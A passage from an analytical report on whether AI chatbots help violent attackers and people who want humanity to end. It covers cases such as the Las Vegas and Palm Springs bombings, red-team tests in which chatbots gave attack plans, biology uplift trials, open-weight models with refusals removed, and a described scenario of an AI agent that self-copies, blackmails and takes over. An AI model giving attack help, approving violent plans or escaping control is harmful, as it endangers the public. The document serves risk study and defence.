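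A rough test of how much an attacker's ideas contributed is whether someone who knew only those ideas could have guessed the target. Lee's and Bartkus's targets were clearly predictable, since a broadcaster that celebrated births and a fertility clinic are natural targets for someone opposed to reproduction. Kaczynski's were fairly predictable, because he mostly chose scientists, engineers and businesspeople. The school shooters' targets were not, because they declared everyone their enemy but attacked people at their own schools. ITS's attack on people waiting for a bus was not predictable either, but that result is ambiguous, because a group that considers everybody guilty can attack anybody without contradicting itself.

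Nearly all of these attackers wanted attention, but for different reasons. Rupnow and Henderson apparently wanted other people to admire them. Lee wanted airtime for a message. Kaczynski's promise to stop killing if a newspaper printed his manifesto suggests that he cared about the argument as well as about himself. The promise was unreliable, however, since the agents who arrested him about seven months after the manifesto appeared found a finished bomb in his cabin. Bartkus may have tried to stream his explosion to win admiration or to spread his message, and he may not have distinguished between the two.

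These differences affect how dangerous a person might become with better means. Someone who wants an attack to express despair has little reason to spend years acquiring a more powerful weapon, since a gun or a home-made bomb is enough for that. Most of the attackers here died during their first attack or soon after it began. Kaczynski was the main exception. He spent seventeen years planning in secret and gradually improving his bombs, but he wanted people to survive. Bartkus wanted all life to end and prepared carefully, partly by questioning an AI chatbot, but his target was one empty building.

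## What AI has done for violent people so far

Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, seems to be the only person who both wanted all life to end and consulted an AI model while preparing an attack. Attackers with different aims have also used chatbots, and their cases are the best evidence of what AI adds in practice. Few of them attempted anything technically difficult, so researchers have also run tests in which volunteers try hard biology tasks with and without AI, or investigators pretend to plan attacks. The cases suggest AI has added little so far, but some of the tests suggest it could add much more.

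### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms, and the local sheriff said it was the first attack he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activity. ChatGPT could still have helped him by saving him time. Because Livelsberger had military training, his case is weak evidence of how much AI helps a beginner.

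Bartkus had no such training. Ding and colleagues report, citing the criminal complaint against his alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, that Bartkus asked an AI chat program about explosives in January 2025, three days before Park came to stay. Nothing in their account suggests that the answers went beyond what he could have found with a web search. Park had allegedly been buying chemicals since October 2022, and investigators found handwritten notes about explosives at his home. The two men then spent about two weeks experimenting, more than three months before the bombing. If the allegations are true, Bartkus probably learned more from Park and from those experiments than from the chatbot.

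Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. A review by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy, reports that he allegedly sent a newspaper a manifesto written with ChatGPT's help. Finnish court records show that he also used ChatGPT to research the attack, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. A stabbing takes no technical knowledge, so ChatGPT can't have given him an ability he lacked. It may have helped him turn a grievance into a manifesto and a plan, which a search engine does not do. Nobody can tell whether he would have given up without it.

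Chatbots can also encourage people who are planning violence. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. This could matter for someone like Park, who posted an appeal to fellow antinatalists and got no public reply, because a chatbot would have answered him at any hour. No efilist is known to have used one for company, but such conversations are private, and police would probably learn of them only after an attack.

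The review in CTC Sentinel lists two other cases from 2025. One was a planned knife attack on an Israeli police station, and the other was a man arrested on Long Island, New York, who allegedly used AI to help build seven home-made devices. The Long Island case is the closest to real uplift because it involved making something, but the review leaves open whether AI gave any of these people an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Florida's attorney general widened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to a news report republished by the House Homeland Security Committee. The suspect in a fatal shooting at Florida State University a year earlier had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

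### What the number of cases means

Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, have systematically counted terrorist and extremist plots that involved generative AI. Their *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, though it analyses twelve. In a recent case, police arrested a Montreal teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack.

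Adam Hadley, founder of the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, writes that the group's tracker contains more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a summary for American water utilities. The tracker includes mass violence with no extremist motive, which probably explains part of why its count is higher than ICCT's. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, but some or all of the attacks might have happened without AI.

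The counts are also hard to interpret because so many people now use chatbots. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 34% of American adults, and 58% of those under 30, had used ChatGPT. If plotters used chatbots in their planning at the rate American adults have used ChatGPT, about a third of plots would involve AI even if it made no difference to any of them. The recorded cases fall well short of that. EU countries alone recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including foiled ones, whereas ICCT found about a dozen AI-assisted plots on two continents in almost two years. Police may not always examine a suspect's chats or publish what they find, so the real share is probably higher. But we should expect AI-assisted plots to increase as chatbots become popular, so the rise DW reports for 2025 does not by itself show that chatbots make plots more dangerous.

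Better evidence that AI helps violent groups comes from Nigeria. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. According to ICCT, the interviews show that fighters used chatbots to improve their weapons and tactics. The militants said they "use it a lot". ICCT also says that jihadist groups train their regional branches to use AI.

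AI is more useful to these fighters than it was to Livelsberger and Bartkus. These fighters belong to organisations that have fought for years, so they can try out an answer, see what goes wrong and ask again. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and nobody can compare the groups' attacks with the ones they would have carried out without AI. Still, 27 people's accounts of regular use are stronger evidence than one man's search history. Like most terrorists, these groups need people left alive, but an organisation like R.I.S.E. or Aum Shinrikyo could use a chatbot in the same way.

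### What AI companies see

AI companies can see far more than police or researchers because they hold users' conversations. The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 concentrate on hacking, fraud and covert influence campaigns, often by people linked to governments. People planning to kill for an ideology rarely appear in them, and people who want humanity to end do not appear as a group. This is weak evidence that such users are rare, because the companies choose which cases to publish and their investigators can more easily spot a network of fake accounts than one person asking unusual questions.

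In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Canada after its staff linked the user's ChatGPT conversations to possible violence, but it did not alert the police, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI's handling of the case became public. OpenAI's test for contacting the police was whether conversations revealed an imminent and credible plan, and it had judged that these did not. It later loosened the test. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* mentions a lawsuit over the shooting.

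In a later case, a 25-year-old investment bank analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), OpenAI's safety systems detected the messages and the company told law enforcement. The FBI brought in local detectives, who found that he had also been stalking her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

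That man had named a victim and described a crime. Someone who wants all life to end may have no particular victim and no date until shortly before an attack, so a rule based on imminent threats against identifiable people is poorly suited to detecting them. Bartkus reportedly asked about explosives, not births or the end of life, and did so months before his attack. The most open attempt to use AI to destroy humanity was probably a stunt. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up a program based on OpenAI's models, called it ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about weapons and posted threats on Twitter.

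A company that reacted to every such message would face mostly false alarms, as with surveys of rare views. If its software wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of a billion users, staff would have to look for the few real attackers among about 100,000 innocent people. Signs of despair narrow the search very little, although many attackers are suicidal. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Nearly all of them pose no danger to others and need help rather than investigation.

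### Whether chatbots refuse to help

Three sets of researchers have tested what chatbots do when the user seems to be planning violence.

| Testers | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), with CNN, late 2025 | 10 popular chatbots, in 18 scenarios | About 75% of responses gave practical help |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO), spring 2026 | The four most-used platforms | All four produced an attack plan in under 12 hours |
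| Tech Against Terrorism, published July 2026 | 27 models, with single requests | About a third of responses gave usable help |

GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that researchers in the CCDH test posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Between 5 November and 11 December 2025, they signalled an interest in violence to the free versions of ten chatbots, on default settings, and then asked for help. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, religious bombings and assassinations. Eight of the ten chatbots regularly gave help. DeepSeek's chatbot ended one conversation about rifles by wishing the user a happy and safe shooting.

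CCDH also measured whether the chatbots tried to talk the user out of violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only 12% of responses did so. Anthropic's Claude probably accounted for most of that 12%. SOFX reports that Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its tests and refused to help in 68%. If every chatbot gave the same number of responses, Claude would account for almost 8 of the 12 percentage points, and the other nine would have discouraged violence only about 5% of the time on average. Snapchat's My AI refused 54% of requests but seldom argued against the plan. The gap between Claude and the rest suggests that companies could have made their chatbots safer in this respect. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, agrees. He told CNN that the companies would have known about these problems but had not necessarily invested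 in protections.

The CCDH result is strong evidence of how those chatbots treated a child who gave obvious warning signs, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a determined attacker, who would probably conceal his age and purpose. Chatbots that helped somebody who hinted at murder would presumably also help somebody who didn't. But a high refusal rate in this test would not show that a chatbot was safe against a more careful person. The tested versions are also a year old.

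CCDH could not measure whether discouragement works, because its testers had no wish to hurt anyone. Discouragement seems most likely to help people whose despair is recent, such as Bartkus after his friend's death, and less likely to help someone who has believed for ten years that life should end and would have heard the objections before.

Investigators from GAO, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes the resulting attack plans as "viable". *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that two of the platforms planned bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two planned attacks on the electricity grid. The four companies mostly responded that they were still improving their safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan,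 who requested the investigation, promised hearings and said that the threat was "no longer theoretical".

The chatbots did produce the plans, as Hassan says, but GAO's investigators did not carry them out, so nobody knows whether the "viable" plans would have worked with real materials, nervous accomplices or guards. The investigators also did not draw up a plan without AI for comparison. Some of the details, such as the dates of large public events, are easy to look up. The chatbots did save the investigators from having to choose among options and put a plan together. That might help someone who is disorganised or easily discouraged, but planning was not what limited most of the attackers in the record. Lee, Bartkus and the school shooters all chose their own targets and reached them.

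Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark is the broadest of the three. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, describes almost 2,500 requests based on how terrorists have used AI. DW reports more than 2,300 requests and says 32% of the answers were usable. Each request was a single message, with no follow-up. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, a person who tried five times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses once tends to refuse again, but the calculation shows why a two-thirds refusal rate would offer little protection against a patient user.

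### Trials of uplift in biology

None of the attacks in those tests could kill most of humanity, however good the advice. Researchers who worry about catastrophe focus more on biology, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches. They ask whether AI would give a novice the knowledge and skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

By 2025, AI models had overtaken most specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published that year, consists of practical questions about laboratory problems, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The test doesn't measure whether a beginner could extract and use a model's knowledge, which three studies have examined in different ways.

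Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while people who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. Each group had only about ten people, and a written plan is still far from a working weapon. But the company decided that it could no longer rule out serious help to people with basic scientific training, and it released the model with stricter safeguards than earlier models had. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

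*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of skills on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on longer programming tasks. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted.

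The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. That gap may close as people become more practised or as the models need less skilful prompting. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting the sensitive information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. The study's weakness is that much of it depends on very few people, as ten participants did all of the written work and most of the 47 others completed a single task.

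The third study took place in a laboratory rather than on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted tasks modelled on the work of virologists. The researchers registered their methods in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

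AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was on one where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance, to 2.6.

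The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but not that AI made no difference. So few people completed the sequence in either group that a trial of this size would have missed even a doubling of the success rate about three times out of four.

AI helped a great deal with answering questions, somewhat less with writing a plan, and only a little with carrying out procedures, which is what an attacker needs to do. These results make sense if the hard part of laboratory work is learned through practice, as Aum's repeated failures also suggest. This obstacle may shrink, because a novice could show a newer model photographs or video of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, and so get some of the help an experienced colleague would give.

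A determined attacker would have some advantages over the volunteers and some disadvantages. The volunteers worked for a few weeks, while Kaczynski spent seventeen years improving his bombs. The volunteers were also novices, but an attacker might have a degree in biology, like the scientists Aum recruited, and none of the three trials measured how much AI helps people with real expertise. But the laboratory volunteers had equipment, materials and a safe place to work, which an attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. They also had no reason to fear being caught or infecting themselves. All three trials used models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones.

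### The barriers in late 2026

As of December 2026, companies make it harder to get dangerous help from the strongest AI models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring their use and restricting access to some abilities. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the best ones that companies keep on their own computers.

Refusals stop some people and delay others. They worked unevenly in the tests above, and ICCT concludes from the Nigerian interviews that terrorist groups get past them easily. Companies therefore also use separate software that detects dangerous biology in conversations and blocks the answers. Anthropic introduced such a system with Claude Opus 4. Protection is probably better for biology than for ordinary violence, because questions about making a pathogen more dangerous are rare and fairly recognisable, whereas questions about knives,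 crowds or travel routes usually come from people with innocent reasons. Stronger protection for biology is sensible if the aim is to prevent the largest catastrophes, but it also means that the CCDH and GAO results are weak evidence of how hard it would be to get help with a biological weapon.

Monitoring works even when a refusal fails, because it leaves a record. Police recovered Livelsberger's questions after his death, and investigators quoted Bartkus's in court papers. The record helps prevent an attack only if somebody notices it in time and acts on it, as happened in Florida but not in Tumbler Ridge.

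Developers also keep their most capable tools for biology and cybersecurity from the general public. Organisations that work in these fields can apply to use versions with fewer safeguards. A hospital laboratory has a record that a company can check, unlike a lone efilist with no employer. An insider could still pass the checks, and the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have qualified for access.

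Open-weight models are the largest gap in these defences. Their developers publish the "weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anybody can run a copy. The developers cannot monitor how people use these copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can undo the training that makes the model refuse requests, and Deutscher Präventionstag reports that models altered in this way complied with almost every request in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. Hadley considers this one of the most important risks. The largest models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it, and smaller ones run on a good home computer.

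Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives governments and companies time to find a new danger before everybody has access to it. The biology trials used models from 2025, which are now more than a year old, and the gap is shorter than that. Somebody who wants the help those novices had can therefore probably get it today from an open-weight model whose use no company monitors.

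So far, attackers have mostly not tried to hide their use of AI. Livelsberger, the Finnish schoolboy and the Florida State suspect all reportedly used ChatGPT on accounts that investigators could trace. People who act out of despair or a wish for attention have little reason to hide their conversations, since they expect to die or become famous, but someone with a long-term plan to kill as many people as possible would have a strong reason to hide them.

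## Whether rare motives become a large risk when AI is capable

One person with the means and a patient plan to kill everyone would be dangerous even if nobody else shared the wish. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) feared that new technology might give ordinary citizens the destructive power that only the leaders of nuclear superpowers had held before. In the extreme case he pictured, a doomsday machine would have "millions of independent fingers" on its button, and one person's irrational act, or even a mistake, would be enough to kill everybody.

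He doubted that the world would ever reach that extreme, because long before anybody had a doomsday button, millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Society might then decay under repeated attacks that nobody could prevent. He thought such attacks would take only "a fanatic or weirdo" with the outlook of people who write computer viruses, not an organised network.

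If smaller disasters came first, governments would have time and reason to restrict the technology. That order is likely with bombs, because an attacker has to build more bombs to kill more people. It is less likely with an infectious disease, which keeps spreading without further work by the attacker, so the first successful attack could also be the largest.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people Rees worried about, actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom argues that people differ so much in character and circumstances that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of them would choose it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people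 today, but he gives no data for this figure.

Bostrom's residual is much wider than the group of people who want humanity to end. It includes people who act out of revenge, ideological hatred or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. He also counts as a disaster any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade, which is far less than an efilist would want.

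Members of the residual threaten civilisation only if some of them have the means to destroy it. Bostrom compares two hypothetical technologies, each of which five semi-skilled people could use with a year's work. If their work produces one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, unless states became far better at stopping small groups. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But a disease that killed billions would also kill the people al-Qaeda claimed to fight for, so its interest in nuclear and biological weapons is weak evidence that it would have released such a disease.

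Bostrom also doubts that persuasion would help much. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous invention would let an average person kill a million people or everyone alive, a range of about four tenfold steps. If every part of that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only when the technology falls within a band about 0.3 of a step wide, or about 8% of the range. The estimate applies to technologies that almost anyone could use. When only a few specialists can use one, Bostrom thinks screening them could make a real difference.

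### Why extinctionists have needed company

Kallenborn and Ackerman start from the same law of large numbers but reach a calmer conclusion. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the 8 billion people alive will decide to exterminate humanity. Some might be so depressed or traumatised that they want to kill themselves and everyone else. Others might have delusions of being commanded to end the world, or beliefs that make sense only to them. If somebody always wants humanity gone, studying motives might seem pointless.

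Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that one person could hardly cause human extinction alone. Every route they examine would be much easier for several people acting together, and in most cases all of them would have to want extinction. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of family obligations, a love affair or a taste for excitement, but hardly anyone would accept everyone's death for such reasons. The group therefore needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies could persuade its members to seek extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible candidates: cathartic utopianism like Aum's, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism.

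A rough calculation shows how much the need for accomplices protects against rare motives. Suppose that one adult in 100,000 wants humanity to end and would kill for it. Such a person who knows 500 adults has about a 0.5% chance of knowing another. Recruiting strangers is risky because any of them might go to the police. If each recruit had a 10% chance of doing so, a plot that needed fourteen recruits, as R.I.S.E. did, would stay secret about 23% of the time (0.9^14). A plot that needed four would stay secret about 66% of the time.

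This protection is incomplete. The internet makes it easier for believers to find one another, as the Palm Springs bomber and his alleged accomplice did. Cults can also use social pressure to get members to help with a plan they would not have chosen themselves.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They think a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, even one with a state's support. But they add that advances such as AI may lower these barriers considerably. In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman said that some people would definitely like to destroy humanity, but that he would not lose sleep over it "at the moment". He said this in September 2023, before AI models outscored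 expert virologists on written laboratory questions.

### Whether AI can replace accomplices

In the same interview, Ackerman described AI as a possible "force multiplier" for small groups. Accomplices give a plotter knowledge, labour, money and encouragement. AI can already offer advice and encouragement and do a great deal of computer work, but it cannot yet do much of the physical work, and it gave the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial little help with their physical work.

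AI is therefore more likely to reduce the number of accomplices an attacker needs than to make them unnecessary. In the example above, a plot that needs four recruits instead of fourteen is almost three times as likely to stay secret. A company that monitors its model can still refuse service or call the police, so using that model carries some of the risk of confiding in a person. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids that risk.

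The group would matter even less if one person could hand the whole task to an AI agent, a program that acts on its own to pursue a goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards could be enough for humans to lose control. It describes an agent that copies itself between data centres, steals money, blackmails opponents and eventually takes over robots. The paper acknowledges that earlier attempts such as ChaosGPT achieved nothing, and it doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is. If the scenario became possible, Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument about groups would no longer apply, since one person with the motive would be enough. The danger would then come mainly from people with access to very strong models, such as the radicalised computer scientist whom Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine inside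 a data centre.

### A chain with invented numbers

The argument that rare motives add up to a large risk can be written as a chain of multiplications. The figures in this example are invented for illustration, except for the number of adults.

| Step | Share of the previous group | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the world | | 5.5 billion |
| Have extinction intent | 1 in 100,000 | 55,000 |
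| Act on it within a decade | 1 in 1,000 | 55 |
| Are capable of a competent attempt | 1 in 100 | 0.55 |

If AI raises the last share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the expected number of people who make a competent attempt in a decade rises from 0.55 to 5.5, although the number who hate humanity stays the same. If these people act independently, the chance of at least one competent attempt in the decade rises from about 42% to more than 99%.

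In the same example, persuading half of the people with extinction intent to give it up would reduce the chance of an attempt from 42% to 24% at the lower capability, but only to 94% at the higher capability. Bostrom's pessimism about persuasion is therefore right if many people have the means, but not if attempts are still rare.

A competent attempt could still fail to cause extinction. If one in 1,000 competent attempts killed everyone (this share is also invented), the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 1,800 per decade before the change and 1 in 180 after it. The result depends as much on this share as on any other, and we cannot estimate this share from the historical record.

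Of the figures in the chain, only the number of adults rests on good data. No survey has measured extinction intent, and the questions that come closest get too many careless answers to detect a view this rare. Bostrom's guess of more than one in a million is about a wider group and is compatible with a figure ten times lower than the one in the chain. The nearest evidence for the share who act is the small fraction of Americans with thoughts of shooting someone who go on to kill, which is a poor guide to how often people act on beliefs about humanity. The nearest evidence for the share who are capable is the laboratory trial of novices, who worked in better conditions than an attacker would.

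The record of attacks is a rough check on the middle of the chain, which predicts that 55 people will act in a decade. If a quarter of them were discovered, we should know of about fourteen. The only clear case from the past ten years is the Palm Springs bomber, who attacked one clinic. The product of the invented shares is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. But people rarely attempt what they think is impossible, so the record would be a poor guide to how many would act if AI made success look possible.

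Multiplying the shares is always correct if each one describes the people who passed the previous step. For the last share, that means knowing how many of the 55 people who act could make a competent attempt. Nobody has measured that, so anyone making the estimate has to borrow a share from another group, such as all adults or volunteers in a trial. The borrowed share is right only if skill is independent of extinction intent and of willingness to act. If people who want humanity gone are less skilled than others, the estimate is too high, and if they work harder to acquire the skill, it is too low. AI could also raise two shares at once, for example if a believer acts because a chatbot makes the plan seem feasible. Some of the people counted may also act together. If five of the 5.5 belonged to one group, they would make one attempt between them.

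Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against using one formula for every kind of catastrophe by multiplying factors such as AI's capability, autonomy and access. When a person misuses AI, for instance, the system may need very little autonomy. They divide the path to extinction into separate transitions, including the spread of the harm, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure of survivors to recover, and ask for evidence about each. By that standard, the chain above leaves out most of the path because it ends when a competent attempt begins.

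### Whether skilled people want to kill

One reason to think the shares are not independent is that people who could cause a catastrophe rarely want to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. He thinks someone able to release a plague would probably have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill strangers for no benefit, while a disturbed loner may want to but lacks the skill and discipline.

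Amodei names three exceptions: Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. These cases show that skilled people sometimes kill strangers, but no one with their level of skill is known to have wanted everyone to die.

Amodei argues that AI could break the link by raising the loner to the level of a trained virologist. The stronger the link has been, the more difference this would make. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 of the 55 people who act could now make a competent attempt, because skilled people almost never share their wish. The chain would then give 0.0055 such people in a decade, which fits the quiet record much better. If AI raised the share to the 1 in 100 assumed earlier, the result would rise a hundredfold. The quiet record may therefore be partly due to a barrier that AI could remove.

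Amodei takes especially seriously the objection that people may not use AI for mass killing even when it would help them. An attack that takes months to prepare requires more patience than most disturbed people have. A biological attack may also infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at chosen victims. He considers these obstacles flimsy protection, because motives can change and some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, prepare for a long time.

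His objection is strongest against people like the school shooters and weaker against extinctionists. Someone who wants everyone dead has no victims to select, and may not mind becoming infected. The need for patience remains the best obstacle, since despair often leads to quick and crude attacks. However, an efilist who believes in a duty to end life could be patient for years, and an AI agent that did more of the work would reduce the patience needed.

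Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible. He worries that the chance of one adds up across millions of people and several years, and says casualties could reach millions or more. He does not estimate the risk that an individual attacker causes extinction.

### Believers who would refuse

Some enemies of technology would surely reject AI on principle, and they would be less capable as a result. But Kaczynski wrote in his manifesto that revolutionaries needed some modern technology to attack the system, and should use it only for that purpose. He used postal services and newspapers, and ITS ran a blog. A follower could use a chatbot in the same way. Refusing AI would also rule out few of the people who want extinction, because efilists do not object to technology and Kaczynski's stricter followers want people to survive.

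A stronger objection is that most adherents reject killing. This is true of academic antinatalists, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and nearly all deep ecologists, and the chain has to reflect it. If a million people thought human extinction would be good and 99.9% of them rejected violence, 1,000 would remain. Peaceful believers do make it hard for the others to organise, because a plotter who looks for help among fellow believers will mostly meet people who are horrified. Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument depends on this difficulty, which AI reduces by giving the plotter less need for other people's help.

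The size of a peaceful movement is therefore also a poor measure of the danger. A doctrine with a million peaceful followers and one violent one is no more dangerous than a doctrine with only the violent one, unless the larger movement produces more violent followers.

### Killing many and killing everyone

An attacker could kill most of humanity and still be far from killing everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes his team's study of whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads were used. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild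 the population.

Vermeer's team nevertheless considered a pandemic a plausible way for humanity to end. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an attacker would have to find and kill them after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible.

Vermeer's study is about AI as the attacker, and a human with AI tools would find the last stage, killing the survivors, harder. By then the attacker might be ill or dead, and the power stations and data centres the tools relied on might have stopped working. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer that survivors would not be safe, because an AI that had taken control could take as long as it liked to kill them. This is a good reply about an AI takeover, but it doesn't apply to a human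 attacker unless the attacker had released such an AI.

This difficulty might deter a careful negative utilitarian, for whom a disaster with survivors could be worse than no disaster. But an attacker who overlooked it could still do terrible harm. A disease that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, would kill more than 1.2 billion people. The people this report describes are therefore much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, even if they want extinction.

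Defenders will also have AI, which could help them detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads while defenders are still working on a cure. They think attackers also have the advantage against power grids and water systems, which often run old software that operators can't easily update. Amodei agrees that attackers have the advantage in biology, because defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He thinks technology might eventually shift the balance towards defenders, but expects prevention to be the main defence until then.

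These arguments are convincing about large epidemics, but less so about extinction. Defenders have to protect nearly everyone quickly to stop an epidemic from killing millions, but they can prevent extinction by keeping a few isolated communities alive for long enough. An attacker therefore has the advantage in causing a large epidemic, but probably a severe disadvantage in causing extinction.

Sabotaging protection against some other danger would need much less ability than a direct attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such attacks "existential spoilers". Their examples include disrupting a mission to deflect an asteroid and removing the safeguards from a superintelligent AI. The saboteur might need only ordinary weapons or a job in the right organisation. They find this more worrying than a direct attack, but it can cause extinction only if another danger is already about to do so. The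 chain above leaves out such saboteurs because it counts only people able to launch a competent attack themselves.

### Cults, doctrines and loners

Apocalyptic cults have been the more dangerous source of attackers so far. Aum Shinrikyo had a leader, money, trained scientists and members used to obeying orders, whereas antinatalists and efilists have mostly had websites. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that every member of a group must want the same end, but a cult doesn't need this if its leader can deceive or coerce some members.

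Cults are less likely than efilists to want everyone dead. Most apocalyptic believers who accept mass death expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that others accept the end of all physical life because they trust that something immortal will remain. Efilists need no such belief and hope that nothing will follow. Cults are better able to kill, but an AI that supplied skill and labour would narrow that gap without changing either group's goals.

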